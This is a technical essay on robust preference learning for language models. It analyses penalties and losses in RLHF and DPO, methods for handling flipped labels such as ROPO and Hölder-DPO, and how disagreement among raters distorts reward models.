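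Mildner, Giampouras and Damoulas (2025), in *Rates of Convergence of Generalised Variational Inference Posteriors under Prior Misspecification*, proved a more general result for divergences that cannot exceed some maximum M. One example is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, which is never more than 1. Let β be the weight on the penalty. The posterior minimizes the total loss plus β times the divergence, so its total cost is no higher than that of the distribution with the lowest loss, whose penalty is at most βM. Dividing by the number of observations n, the posterior's average loss on the data exceeds the lowest possible by at most

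βM/n

for any prior whatsoever. With further conditions on the loss and the set Π, Mildner and colleagues show that the posterior concentrates on the best parameters at a rate just slower than 1/n.

Changing the penalty for departing from the prior can guard against priors that make Bayes' rule fail even with infinite data. In an example by Diaconis and Freedman, observations scatter symmetrically around an unknown center, and the shape of the scatter is also unknown. With a natural-looking prior on both, the Bayesian posterior can swing forever between two wrong values on either side of the center. Mildner and colleagues prove that any suitable bounded penalty leads to the right center. Their general result does not cover the Rényi experiments, because the Rényi penalty becomes infinite when two distributions do not overlap.

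A bounded penalty does this by limiting how much the prior can matter. With enough data, the posterior will be close to the region with the lowest loss, even if the prior gave that region no probability. But if the loss is wrong, the posterior will go to the wrong place just as reliably. Mildner and colleagues suggest multiplying total variation by the square root of n, so that the prior keeps more influence and the posterior does not follow the data too closely.

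### Three places for a divergence in preference training

When researchers propose a new divergence for RLHF, its effect depends on where they put it.

| Role | What it compares | Standard choice | What a replacement changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the loss | Recorded choices and the Bradley–Terry model | KL, through maximum likelihood | The fitted reward |
| Penalty | The policy and π_ref | KL(π ‖ π_ref) | The target policy π* |
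| Yardstick | The policy and a fixed target π* | KL(π ‖ π*) | Which imperfect approximation training reaches |

Only a new loss or a new penalty alters the update itself. A new yardstick, like the choice between the two directions of KL, matters only when the model cannot match the target, but it can then have strange effects. Knoblauch and colleagues demonstrate this with 100 observations from an equal mixture of two normal distributions. The exact posterior has two equally good peaks because the labels of the two components are interchangeable, but the approximation could have only one. With a Rényi divergence as the yardstick, the approximation centered on a value worse than those around it, and its predictions missed both components. With the same divergence as the penalty, the approximation centered on one of the two peaks.

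The Rule of Three applies separately to each step of RLHF. When developers fit the reward model, the unknown θ is the reward parameters, and the usual loss is the negative log likelihood of the raters' choices. If raters do not follow Bradley–Terry, the theorem implies that this loss is the part to change. In the policy step, a response takes the place of θ, the loss is −r(x, y), and the penalty is β KL(π ‖ π_ref). An error in the reward is therefore an error in the loss, and changing the penalty will not correct it. As β goes to zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring responses under any penalty that stays finite.

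But developers do not let β go to zero. At a fixed β, the penalty determines how far a given score can move the probability of a response, and therefore how much damage a wrong score can do. Later proposals for new penalties, such as the chi-squared penalty for poorly covered responses, use this to limit how much reward errors affect the policy. They do not correct the reward itself, and how well they work does not follow from the modularity theorem.

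### Coherence: the case for keeping KL

The main objection to changing the penalty is that the result then depends on how the evidence is divided up. In *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions* (2013; journal version 2016), Bissiri, Holmes and Walker allow any additive loss in place of the log likelihood, but they require coherence. Updating on one batch of data and then on another, with the first posterior as the new prior, must give the same result as updating on all the data at once. They prove that the penalty must then be the KL divergence.

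The KL update passes this test because the exponential factors from successive rounds multiply, so their rewards simply add up.

The chi-squared divergence fails the test. Write w(y) = π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) for the factor by which training changes the probability of a response. The new objective is

E_π[r] − (β/2) E_ref[(w − 1)²]

where E_ref is an average under π_ref. The probabilities must still sum to one, so E_ref[w] = 1. Setting the derivative to zero under this constraint gives r − β(w − 1) = λ for every response, with λ a constant. Taking the average under π_ref makes the middle term vanish, so λ is the mean reward r̄ under π_ref. The solution is

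π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) = 1 + (r(x, y) − r̄)/β

This holds as long as the right-hand side is nonnegative for every response. If a response's reward is more than β below the mean, its probability is zero and the constant has to be recalculated for the remaining responses. Under this penalty, probability grows linearly with reward instead of exponentially.

The table shows the probability of the better of two responses, with π_ref = (0.5, 0.5), β = 1, and two rounds of feedback that each give rewards of 1 and 0.

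| Penalty | Both rounds at once | After one round | After two rounds, with the reference reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.881 | 0.731 | 0.881 |
| Chi-squared | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.9375 |

If the chi-squared update uses all the evidence at once, the rewards are 2 and 0 with a mean of 1, so the factors are 2 and 0. If the evidence is split into two rounds, the first round moves the policy to (0.75, 0.25). The mean reward under this new reference is 0.75, so the better response's next factor is 1.25 and its probability rises to 0.9375. The single update permanently eliminates the worse response, while two rounds with the same evidence leave it with a probability of about 6%.

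The chi-squared policy also depends on the order in which batches of ratings arrive, which is undesirable for a chatbot. If one round gives rewards of 1 and 0 and the other gives 0.5 and 0, the policy ends at 0.844 when the stronger evidence comes first and at 0.859 when it comes last.

The theorem covers only the g-divergences, which average some function g of the ratio of two distributions. Bissiri and Walker (2009), in *On Bayesian learning from Bernoulli observations*, describe KL as the only coherent member of this class. The class includes chi-squared but not Rényi's divergence, which takes the logarithm of such an average. According to *Valid belief updates for prequentially additive loss functions arising in Semi-Modular Inference* (2022), a single example in which every other g-divergence fails is enough to prove that KL is necessary. KL is therefore the only g-divergence guaranteed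 to be coherent in every problem, though another divergence might still be coherent in a particular one.

The argument also needs losses that add up across observations. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) notes that this assumption is unreasonable for ranking losses, dependent data and problems with global constraints, and that coherence does not single out KL in such cases. A loss that sums over separate comparisons appears to meet the requirement, but a loss that scores a whole ranking of responses together may not. The paper also points out that the likelihood fixes the scale of the loss in ordinary Bayesian inference, while anyone who replaces the likelihood has to choose a scale. In RLHF that scale is 1/β, so the theorem does not determine how strong the penalty should be, even if a developer accepts coherence and keeps KL.

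Knoblauch and colleagues reply that coherence is only desirable if one trusts the prior and has unlimited computing power, and they set out to drop both assumptions. They have a point, because if we choose a penalty out of distrust for the prior and then use the first posterior as the next prior, the penalty applies the same distrust to the evidence from the first round. But I don't think distrust of the prior fully answers the objection, since a person with a doubtful prior can still reasonably want the order of the data not to matter.

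A more practical reply is that developers can always recompute from the original prior. If they keep the original π_ref and add up the rewards from all rounds, the chi-squared policy in the example is 1.0 however the feedback arrived. This requires them to store the old feedback or the old reward models. Storing the original reference model is easier, and many training runs already keep a copy in memory to calculate the penalty. The objection is stronger when developers reset the reference during training, because under any penalty other than KL, the number and timing of the resets change the target policy.

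### What a wrong prior means for a language model

In statistics, a prior is wrong if it misrepresents what people know, and it does the most harm when it gives little probability to the truth. A reference model is not a belief about an unknown fact, so there is no true parameter to which it could give too little probability. It can still be a bad starting point if it rarely produces good answers, because under the KL penalty those answers then need a large reward advantage to become common. A language model normally gives every possible text some probability, but that probability can be too small to matter in practice.

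Knoblauch and colleagues recommend a new penalty for users of Bayesian neural networks who are stuck with a poor prior because they cannot interpret the weights it describes. Developers can also improve the reference model itself, because they can read what it writes. If the writing is bad, they can train the model on better examples before they collect any preferences.

If they change the penalty instead, robustness to a bad reference model conflicts with protection against a bad reward. Total variation shows this clearly. Moving probability from one response to another costs β per unit moved, however rare the second response was, so the best policy removes all probability from every response that scores more than β below the top one. Suppose that the reference model produces some response once in a million times, that this response has a proxy reward of 1, and that everything else scores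 0. With β = 0.1, the three penalties give very different policies:

| Penalty | Probability of the rare response after training |
|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 0.0011% |
| KL | 2.2% |
| Total variation | 100% |

Total variation gives the best result if the rare response is an excellent answer to which the reference model assigns far too little probability, but the worst result if the response is gibberish that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. Chi-squared gives the best result in the gibberish case. The proxy reward and the reference probability are the same in both cases, so any penalty that depends only on these two numbers has the same effect in both.

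## Flipped preference labels: Hölder-DPO and its rivals

A flipped label records the opposite of what the rater preferred, for example because the rater misclicked, misread the prompt or mixed up the two responses. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites studies that found that 20% to 40% of labels were wrong or ambiguous, whether people or language models supplied them. Flips make the likelihood wrong, so the loss is the part to change, and researchers have proposed several replacements for the log loss in DPO.

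### What the log loss learns

In the usual model, every label flips independently with the same probability ε, which is below one half. If a share p* of honest choices would go to response A, the share of recorded choices for A is

p = (1 − ε) p* + ε (1 − p*)

If the true probability that A is preferred to B is p* = 0.9 and 20% of labels are flipped, A is labeled the winner with probability p = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Liang and colleagues prove that the best fit under DPO's loss is p. A still ranks above B, because p exceeds one half whenever p* does, but the fitted reward difference falls from 2.20 to 1.05.

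Strong preferences shrink more than weak ones. A true preference of 0.6 becomes 0.56, which keeps about 60% of the reward difference, while one of 0.9 keeps only 48%. Even a unanimous preference appears as 0.8, so no fitted difference can exceed log 4, or 1.39. A developer can't correct this uneven shrinkage by lowering β, since that would stretch every difference by the same factor.

Real datasets often have only one label per pair, so a model flexible enough to fit each pair separately can push the probability of every recorded choice toward 1, including the flipped ones.

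### Losses that need the flip rate

The most direct repair is the classical one of writing a better likelihood. Let q be the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice. If labels flip at rate ε, the log loss becomes

−log[(1 − ε) q + ε (1 − q)]

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, start from this loss but set it aside because its average over random flips differs from the DPO loss on clean labels. With the right ε, though, its minimum is still at the true preference of 0.9, because it is the log loss of a correct model. The loss is also redescending, so very surprising choices have little influence. With ε = 0.2, a recorded choice that the model considers 1% likely has about 3% of the influence it would have in DPO, because a flip is the more likely explanation.

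Conservative DPO, which Mitchell proposed in 2023, uses a weighted sum instead:

−(1 − ε) log q − ε log(1 − q)

This is an upper bound on the previous loss, but it is minimized at a different point. With ε = 0.2, every recorded choice counts as 0.8 of a vote for the chosen response and 0.2 of a vote for the rejected one. This has the same effect as flipping the labels a second time, so a recorded preference of 0.74 becomes 0.64. The method still helps against overfitting, because on a pair with a single label it stops at q = 0.8, whereas DPO would continue toward 1.

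Chowdhury and colleagues change the sign of the second term and rescale:

[−(1 − ε) log q + ε log(1 − q)] / (1 − 2ε)

Each recorded choice now counts as 4/3 of a vote for the chosen response and minus 1/3 of a vote for the rejected one. If 74 of 100 recorded choices favor A, the corrected tally is 90 to 10, which is the true preference. Averaged over random flips, the loss on a label equals the DPO loss on the clean label.

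They also prove a bound on how far the trained policy's reward falls short of the optimal policy's. For n comparisons and a policy with d parameters, the shortfall is at most of order

1/(1 − 2ε) × √(d/n)

To keep the same bound, a developer needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as with clean labels, which is about 2.8 times as many at 20% flips and 25 times at 40%. The result assumes that honest raters follow Bradley–Terry, the flip rate is known, the policy's log probabilities are linear in a fixed set of features, and the reference model's responses cover those features well. For neural networks in general, the bound on the parameter error includes a term that does not go to zero with more data.

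The estimate depends heavily on the assumed flip rate. If a developer assumes 10% when the truth is 20%, the estimate is 0.80 instead of 0.90. If the developer assumes 30%, the corrected tally is 110 to −10, and the loss keeps falling as q approaches 1. The loss also falls without limit on any pair with a single label, whatever the assumed rate, because the negative vote lowers it further as the model becomes more certain. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that when a label is flipped, their updates go further in the wrong direction than DPO's, but they argue that the average update is right. In practice, they choose ε by cross-validation.

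Their main experiment trains GPT-2 Large to continue IMDb film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier provides the true reward, and they flipped 40% of the 10,000 training labels. After 1,000 training steps, the mean reward was 0.99 for the unbiased loss, 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for conservative DPO. DPO on clean labels also reached 0.99. When they used the losses to train a separate reward model, however, conservative labels beat the ordinary loss, 0.87 to 0.78, while the unbiased loss still scored highest at 0.94.

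Whole-label flips are only one kind of recording error. In *Inducing Robustness in a 2-dimensional Direct Preference Optimisation Paradigm*, Shashidhar, Ritik and colleagues (2025) consider annotators who score each segment of a response from 0 to 4. They model the noise as a random shift of up to one point that narrows the gap between the preferred and rejected responses, and they train on the average loss over these shifts.

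### ROPO: discounting labels that contradict the model

Liang and colleagues wanted a loss that works without the flip rate. Up to a constant factor, theirs is

−log q + α (1 − q)

with α = 14 in their main experiments. The first term is the DPO loss. In the second, the loss for a choice and the loss for the opposite choice always add up to 1. Random flips therefore turn the average of this term into (1 − 2ε) times its clean value, plus ε. The minimum stays where it was for any ε below one half, so nobody needs to know the rate.

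The drawback is that the second term alone is always minimized by giving probability 1 to whichever response the majority prefers, as Liang and colleagues prove. They keep some of the log loss partly because it gives softer preferences, but with α = 14 it softens them little. A recorded preference of 0.74 becomes 0.97, and a 60–40 split with no flipped labels becomes 0.89.

ROPO's second term also helps to find flipped labels. Log loss can do this reliably only when the model is already close to its best fit. With 30% flips and true preferences of 60%, the model's probabilities must be within four percentage points of their final values to guarantee that a flipped label has a higher loss than a clean one. With ROPO's second term, they only need to be within 50 points. During training, ROPO periodically discards the 20% of labels with the highest loss. It then samples new responses to the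 discarded prompts and adds comparisons that treat an original response as better than a new one.

On TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries, GPT-4 compared each trained Mistral-7B model's summaries with the dataset's preferred summaries. The table shows how often GPT-4 chose each model's summary.

| Method | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.0% | 56.8% | 49.6% |
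| Conservative DPO | 59.4% | 56.6% | 49.4% |
| Unbiased loss | 62.4% | 54.4% | 52.6% |
| ROPO | 79.0% | 77.8% | 75.8% |

Liang and colleagues take ROPO's 16-point lead without added flips as a sign that the original dataset is noisy. Some of the lead may come from the extra comparisons, which were not used for the other methods. An ablation on another dataset, UltraFeedback, measures the effect of each part of ROPO. With 40% flips, the new loss raised the win rate from DPO's 82.7% to 86.3%. Then adding filtering raised it to 88.1%, and adding the extra comparisons lowered it slightly, to 87.7%. The loss thus contributed about twice as much as filtering, although Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective part. Without added flips, the new loss alone did worse than DPO, with a win rate of 89.2% compared with 90.6%.

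### How Hölder-DPO works

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, apply the standard GVI repair for a wrong likelihood. Where DPO matches the model's choice probabilities to the recorded choices in KL divergence, they use a Hölder divergence, a family that includes the density power divergence, and settle on that member. The loss they train with is the average over recorded choices of

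−(1 + γ) q^γ + γ q^(1+γ)

with γ = 2 by default. It needs only the probabilities that DPO already computes.

The main theorem of Fujisawa and colleagues concerns how much a flipped label influences the trained parameters. When a flipped label presents the worst response as the best, its effect on DPO's parameters approaches a constant as the contradiction grows. The same is true of conservative DPO, where the constant is lower, and of the unbiased loss, where it is higher. Hölder-DPO multiplies the DPO gradient by q^γ, where q is the probability the model assigns to the recorded choice. With γ = 2, a choice that the model considers 1% likely keeps one ten-thousandth of its gradient, and the influence falls to zero as q does. Fujisawa and colleagues prove that none of the five existing losses they examined has this property, which is called redescending. The five did not include the likelihood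 that models label flips explicitly.

The second part of the method estimates ε. Suppose flipped labels contribute almost nothing to the loss. The model is then fitting only the clean part of the data, which makes up a share 1 − ε of the total. Fujisawa and colleagues multiply the model's probabilities by an adjustable scale, and the best value of this scale estimates the clean share. (This is why they chose the density power divergence, because a rival in the Hölder family is unaffected by the scale.) The estimator they use in practice is

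ε̂ = max{0, 1 − q̄ × Σ q_i^γ / Σ q_i^(1+γ)}

where q_i is the model's probability for the i-th recorded choice and q̄ is the mean of these probabilities. If a model gives probability 1 to 80 recorded choices and 0 to the other 20, the ratio of sums is 1, q̄ is 0.8, and the estimate is 20%. The method then marks the 20% of labels with the lowest q as flipped.

The method depends on the tail assumption that the true model gives flipped labels such low probability that the average of q^γ over them is close to zero. This is reasonable for clear-cut comparisons. The table compares the average of q² over flipped and clean labels when q comes from the true model. Its last column shows the value that the theoretical form of the estimator, which sums exactly over both outcomes, would give with 20% of labels flipped.

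| True preference | Average over flipped labels | Average over clean labels | Estimated flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 19.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.73 | 17.5% |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 2.9% |

When a preference is split 60–40, a flipped label looks almost the same as a clean one, so the estimator misses most of the flips even when it uses the true model.

### Experiments with Hölder-DPO

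Fujisawa and colleagues repeated the film-review task with flip rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Hölder-DPO had the highest average reward at every rate, and its reward fell only slightly as the flip rate rose. Its estimate of ε was accurate up to 20% flips and then leveled off. They also varied γ with the flip rate fixed at 40%. Precision in the table is the share of marked labels that were really flipped. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

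| γ | Average reward | Estimated flip rate | Precision | Share of flipped labels found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.898 | 25% | 64% | 40% |
| 2 | 0.942 | 24% | 93% | 55% |
| 4 | 0.945 | 31% | 89% | 69% |
| 6 | 0.956 | 41% | 83% | 86% |
| 8 | 0.947 | 44% | 79% | 86% |

With the default of γ = 2, Hölder-DPO is therefore usually right when it marks a label as flipped, but it misses nearly half of the flips. Setting γ to 6 gives almost the correct rate, but choosing that value requires already knowing the rate. The rewards in such comparisons also depend heavily on training settings, since Chowdhury and colleagues had reported 0.99 for the unbiased loss on the same task with the same share of flips.

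For dialogue, Fujisawa and colleagues used Golden HH, a version of Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset in which GPT-4's answers replace low-quality responses. They flipped up to 40% of its 42,500 training labels and trained two small models, Qwen-2.5-1.5B and Phi-2. Hölder-DPO had the highest win rate on both. With Phi-2, it was the only method to win more than half of its comparisons against GPT-4's answers, as judged by a GPT-4-family model, and it identified flipped labels almost perfectly.

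A test on OASST1, a dataset of conversations in 35 languages, used larger models, with 40% of the preference labels flipped. With the 8-billion-parameter Ministral, Hölder-DPO won 63.1% of comparisons, against 58.0% for DPO, 57.4% for the unbiased loss and 60.6% for Dr. DPO, a method that gives less weight to labels with a high loss. The methods ranked in the same order with the 12-billion-parameter NeMo.

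These datasets suit the method because the clean labels in both are close to unanimous, which makes the tail assumption nearly true. In the film-review task, the classifier always ranks a given pair the same way, and the experimenters dropped pairs with nearly equal scores. In Golden HH, the preferred answer comes from a much stronger model.

Fujisawa and colleagues then applied the method to Anthropic's original dataset without adding any flips, and it estimated that about 25% of the labels were wrong, though nobody knows the true figure. When they read the examples the method had marked, they found many prompts that a model should refuse, such as a request for instructions on snorting cocaine, where both responses gave information. A rater choosing between two bad answers may choose inconsistently even if each choice is recorded correctly.

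Removing the marked labels raised the win rate of every method, and plain DPO on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO on the original data. The marked labels evidently hurt training, whether or not anyone had flipped them. The result suggests the new loss may be more valuable as a filter than as the final training objective.

### Can a loss tell a flip from a weak preference?

A recorded preference of 0.74 could come from a true preference of 0.9 with 20% flips, from 0.8 with 10%, or from 0.74 with none. These three cases produce identical data, so if the model can fit each pair freely, a loss can recover 0.9 in the first case only with a further assumption.

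The exact density power loss does not add one. For a single pair it contains a sum over both possible choices, and if q now denotes the model's probability that a rater prefers A, the average loss is

−(1 + γ)[p q^γ + (1 − p)(1 − q)^γ] + γ[q^(1+γ) + (1 − q)^(1+γ)]

Its derivative with respect to q is

−γ(1 + γ)(p − q)[q^(γ−1) + (1 − q)^(γ−1)]

The last bracket is always positive, so the only minimum is at q = p. Minimizing the exact loss therefore gives 0.74, as minimizing the log loss does. At that minimum, the theoretical form of the estimator gives zero flips because the fitted model matches the data exactly.

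Hölder-DPO does something else because its loss is an approximation. Fujisawa and colleagues consider the sum over possible outcomes intractable, since a data point in their notation includes the prompt and both responses. They replace it with an average over the choices that raters actually made. With γ = 2, the average loss for one pair becomes

p(−3q² + 2q³) + (1 − p)[−3(1 − q)² + 2(1 − q)³]

The derivative of the first part is −6p q(1 − q), and that of the second is +6(1 − p) q(1 − q). Together they give

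−6 q(1 − q)(2p − 1)

If p is above one half, this is negative for every q between 0 and 1, so the loss keeps falling until the model assigns probability 1 to A being better. The size of the majority affects only how fast this happens. As in ROPO's second term, the losses for a choice and its opposite sum to a constant, here −1, which is why the method tolerates flips without being given their rate.

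At γ = 1, the training loss is the squared error of the predicted probability, apart from a constant, and minimizing it gives a probability of 0.74. This may be why the reward in the film-review test rose so much between γ = 1 and γ = 2. When γ is above 2, certainty in either direction is a local minimum of the loss. With γ = 4 and a 60–40 split, a model that initially gives the majority's choice a probability below 45% will move to the minority's choice.

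The table shows the preference a model would learn under each loss for a single pair with unlimited labels. Methods that need a flip rate assume 20% throughout.

| Loss | True 0.9, 20% flips | True 0.6, 20% flips | True 0.6, no flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss (DPO) | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Flip likelihood or unbiased loss | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| ROPO, α = 14 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
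| Exact density power loss | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Hölder-DPO estimates a preference of 1, which is accurate when people nearly agree. When 20% of labels are flipped and the true preference is 0.99, the log loss gives 0.79, while Hölder-DPO is off by 0.01. At the same flip rate but a true preference of 0.6, the log loss is off by 0.04 and Hölder-DPO by 0.40. Hölder-DPO is the closer of the two only if the true preference is above 0.86.

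For a 60–40 split, the trained policy would stop producing the response that 40% of people prefer. The KL penalty does not prevent this, because certainty corresponds to an infinite reward difference, which no finite β can offset. Training that stops early will not reach that point, because the gradient on a 60–40 pair is one fifth of the gradient on a unanimous one and shrinks as q approaches 1.

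The same effect distorts the estimate of ε. If annotators honestly split 75–25 on every pair in a dataset, with no flipped labels, a fully trained model would put all its probability on the majority's choices, and the estimate would be 25%, the same as for Anthropic's data. In an appendix, Fujisawa and colleagues acknowledge that they treat the majority opinion as the truth and say that "minority opinions deviating from this majority are noise to be filtered out". They consider this reasonable for removing toxicity or following instructions, but inappropriate for forming opinions or for deliberation. They also list the coarse approximation as a limitation and hope for a more precise one, but for pairs that the model can fit freely, a more precise one would remove the tolerance to flips.

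In a real model, pairs share parameters, which can supply the missing information. In the earlier example of the faulty interface, the recorded rates of 70%, 70% and 82% fit no set of Bradley–Terry scores, but they fit a Bradley–Terry model with flips at only one flip rate. Maximum likelihood under that model recovers both the 10% flip rate and the true reward difference of 1.10 per step. The exact density power loss with γ = 2 gives 0.81, hardly better than the log loss at 0.80. Hölder-DPO's training loss pushes the difference up without limit.

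So the better likelihood performs best here, provided that honest choices follow Bradley–Terry. Even then, the 10% is a flip rate only if the interface reversed those labels. If nine in ten raters followed the original scores and the rest had exactly the opposite tastes, the recorded rates would also be 70%, 70% and 82%.

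## Raters who disagree, and preferences that Bradley–Terry cannot express

When raters want different things, the Bradley–Terry model can be wrong even if every label is accurate, because it gives each response a single reward that holds for everyone. Removing or correcting flipped labels, which record the opposite of what a rater wanted, does not fix this.

### How much of the disagreement is error?

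In early RLHF projects, agreement on paired comparisons was about 63% to 77%. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), researchers and raters agreed on 77% of comparisons in a 2020 summarization project. The raters for InstructGPT agreed with one another 73% of the time, even after OpenAI screened them partly for agreement with its researchers. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports 63% agreement for Anthropic's raters. In an even earlier project, raters choosing the best of four texts matched the researchers' choice only 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 25% by chance.

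Agreement is not much higher in newer papers. Human raters agreed on nearly 80% of 300 comparisons in *TaP* (2025). In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three raters compared 400 pairs of dementia-care dialogues and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

These rates mix mistakes with differences of opinion. If a share p of raters prefers one response, two raters picked at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so 73% agreement corresponds to p = 0.84. The other 16% of choices might be mistakes by raters who all want the same thing, or the considered view of a minority.

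Asking the same person twice helps to separate slips from real disagreement. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared chatbot answers written with and without stored information about them, then judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The rate was 74% where they had first called one response much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. If every change was a reversal, a rater with a fixed opinion would have to choose the response they like less 20% of the time in each round to match the 68%. Slips at that rate alone would account for most of the disagreement in the early projects. But the sample is tiny (the margin of error is about 11 points either way), and personalized answers may be unusually hard to compare.

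*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports similar instability in two larger datasets that use a 100-point scale. When the same person scored identical or similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases in PRISM, where people rate chatbot replies, and in 36% in PluriHarms, where they rate how harmful prompts are. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100.

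This kind of noise may not cancel out. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points lower on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between inconsistency and lower scores could be an artifact, since someone who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters produces a better reward model.

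*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence for real differences of opinion. Its two datasets contain 10,000 and 12,000 pairs, with at least three raters per pair. Raters favored opposite responses in 39% of pairs in the first dataset and 24% in the second. Zhang and colleagues read a sample of these disagreements and traced more than 75% of them to matters such as length, technical level or a vague prompt. In one pair, for example, the answers to a question about whether gold or silver makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long. Mistakes in a response, which some raters may have missed or minded less, played a part in 14% and 24% of the sampled disagreements in the two datasets, respectively.

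The two findings are compatible. People have a reason to disagree when one answer is long and the other short, but Zhang and colleagues did not test whether a rater who chose the short answer would choose it again. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) separates systematic from random disagreement because a model can learn only the systematic part. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) concedes that telling genuine variation from error is still hard in practice.

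Standard reward models do not preserve the difference between pairs that divide raters and pairs on which they agree. Developers often replace the individual labels with a majority vote, which turns a 60–40 split into unanimity before training starts. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models both on majority votes and on all the individual labels. Both kinds of model assigned the two responses rewards about as far apart on divided pairs as on pairs where raters agreed.

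### A cycle and a mild majority

Suppose three equally large groups of raters rank three responses, from best to worst, as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two thirds of raters then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The population's preferences form a cycle even though each rater is consistent.

Setting the derivative of the average log loss to zero gives one condition for every response a:

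Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b P(a preferred to b)

where the sums run over the other responses and all pairs are compared equally often. The wins that the model predicts for a response must add up to the wins it really had. In the cycle, each response wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other, for a total of 1. Equal rewards predict ½ + ½ = 1 for every response, and the loss is convex, so this is the only solution apart from adding a constant. The fitted model predicts an even split on every pair, and the policy step leaves the reference model unchanged at any β. However much feedback the developers collect, the policy stays where it started.

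The result also depends on which pairs raters compare. If they compare only A with B and B with C, the fit puts A above C by 2 log 2, or about 1.39. The model then predicts that 80% of people prefer A to C, although two thirds prefer C.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) describe the general pattern in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity. They prove that, with unlimited data and every pair equally likely, the fitted rewards rank responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a rater prefers the response to another one. This follows from the condition above, because its left-hand side increases with r(a) and its right-hand side is the Borda count times the number of other responses.

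Borda count is a voting rule that can overrule a majority. If 60% of raters rank the responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, then A wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and 100% with C, for an average of 70%. B therefore gets the highest reward, although most raters rank A first. Without C, A would get the higher reward. This isn't obviously a bad outcome, since nobody ranks B last, but few developers know they have chosen this rule.

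Disagreement is more troubling when a few people need something badly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of value if an answer mentions the grant, and the other 20% gain 10. Mentioning it is worth 1.2 units on average. If everyone picks the answer that is better for them, the fitted reward is higher for leaving the grant out, by log 4, or 1.39. With β = 1 and two answers that start out equally likely, the trained chatbot mentions the grant 20% of the time. With β = 0.1, it does so about once in a million answers.

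Random variation in users' choices can partly reveal how strong their preferences are. If each user follows Bradley–Terry with their own rewards, the wealthy users choose the answer without the grant only 73% of the time, and the others almost never do. The overall share choosing that answer falls to 58%, still a majority. Beyond a certain point, greater need barely changes the share, because a person who already chooses the same answer almost every time cannot choose it much more often.

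Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always rank responses by average value from pooled comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Bradley–Terry does recover that ranking if hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every response. The researchers also warn that giving more weight to intense preferences could be dangerous, because it favors the people with the most extreme preferences.

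A model can still detect that hidden context matters. Their alternative predicts a distribution of scores for each response and can then rank responses by a low percentile of that distribution. They tested it on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset, where raters judged half of the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on both halves scored the harmful response higher on 25% of a set of jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's safety training. Ranking by the first percentile cut this to 13%, while accuracy at predicting which response raters found more helpful fell only from 68% to 66%.

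### When the policy cannot express the reward

Two-stage RLHF, which fits a reward model and then optimizes against it, shares all these problems with DPO. DPO also has the problem described earlier, which arises even if raters follow Bradley–Terry perfectly. A limited network can represent only some policies, and these imply only some reward functions, so DPO settles on a pseudo-true reward function that depends on the mix of pairs in the data.

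*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* illustrates this with three responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. At θ = 0, all three are equally likely. Increasing θ makes A more likely and B less likely, and decreasing it does the reverse.

If nearly all comparisons are between A and C, DPO with β = 1 sets θ = 1 to match A's reward advantage of 1 over C. This makes B, the best response, less likely. If nearly all comparisons are between A and B, θ ends at −0.5 and B becomes more likely. Two-stage RLHF first fits a separate reward for each of the three responses, then finds the θ with the highest penalized reward. The mix of pairs therefore doesn't matter as long as there is enough data on each.

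| Training with β = 1 | A | B | C | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs A and C | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.85 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs A and B | 19% | 51% | 31% | 2.20 |
| Two-stage RLHF, any mix | 9% | 67% | 24% | 2.42 |

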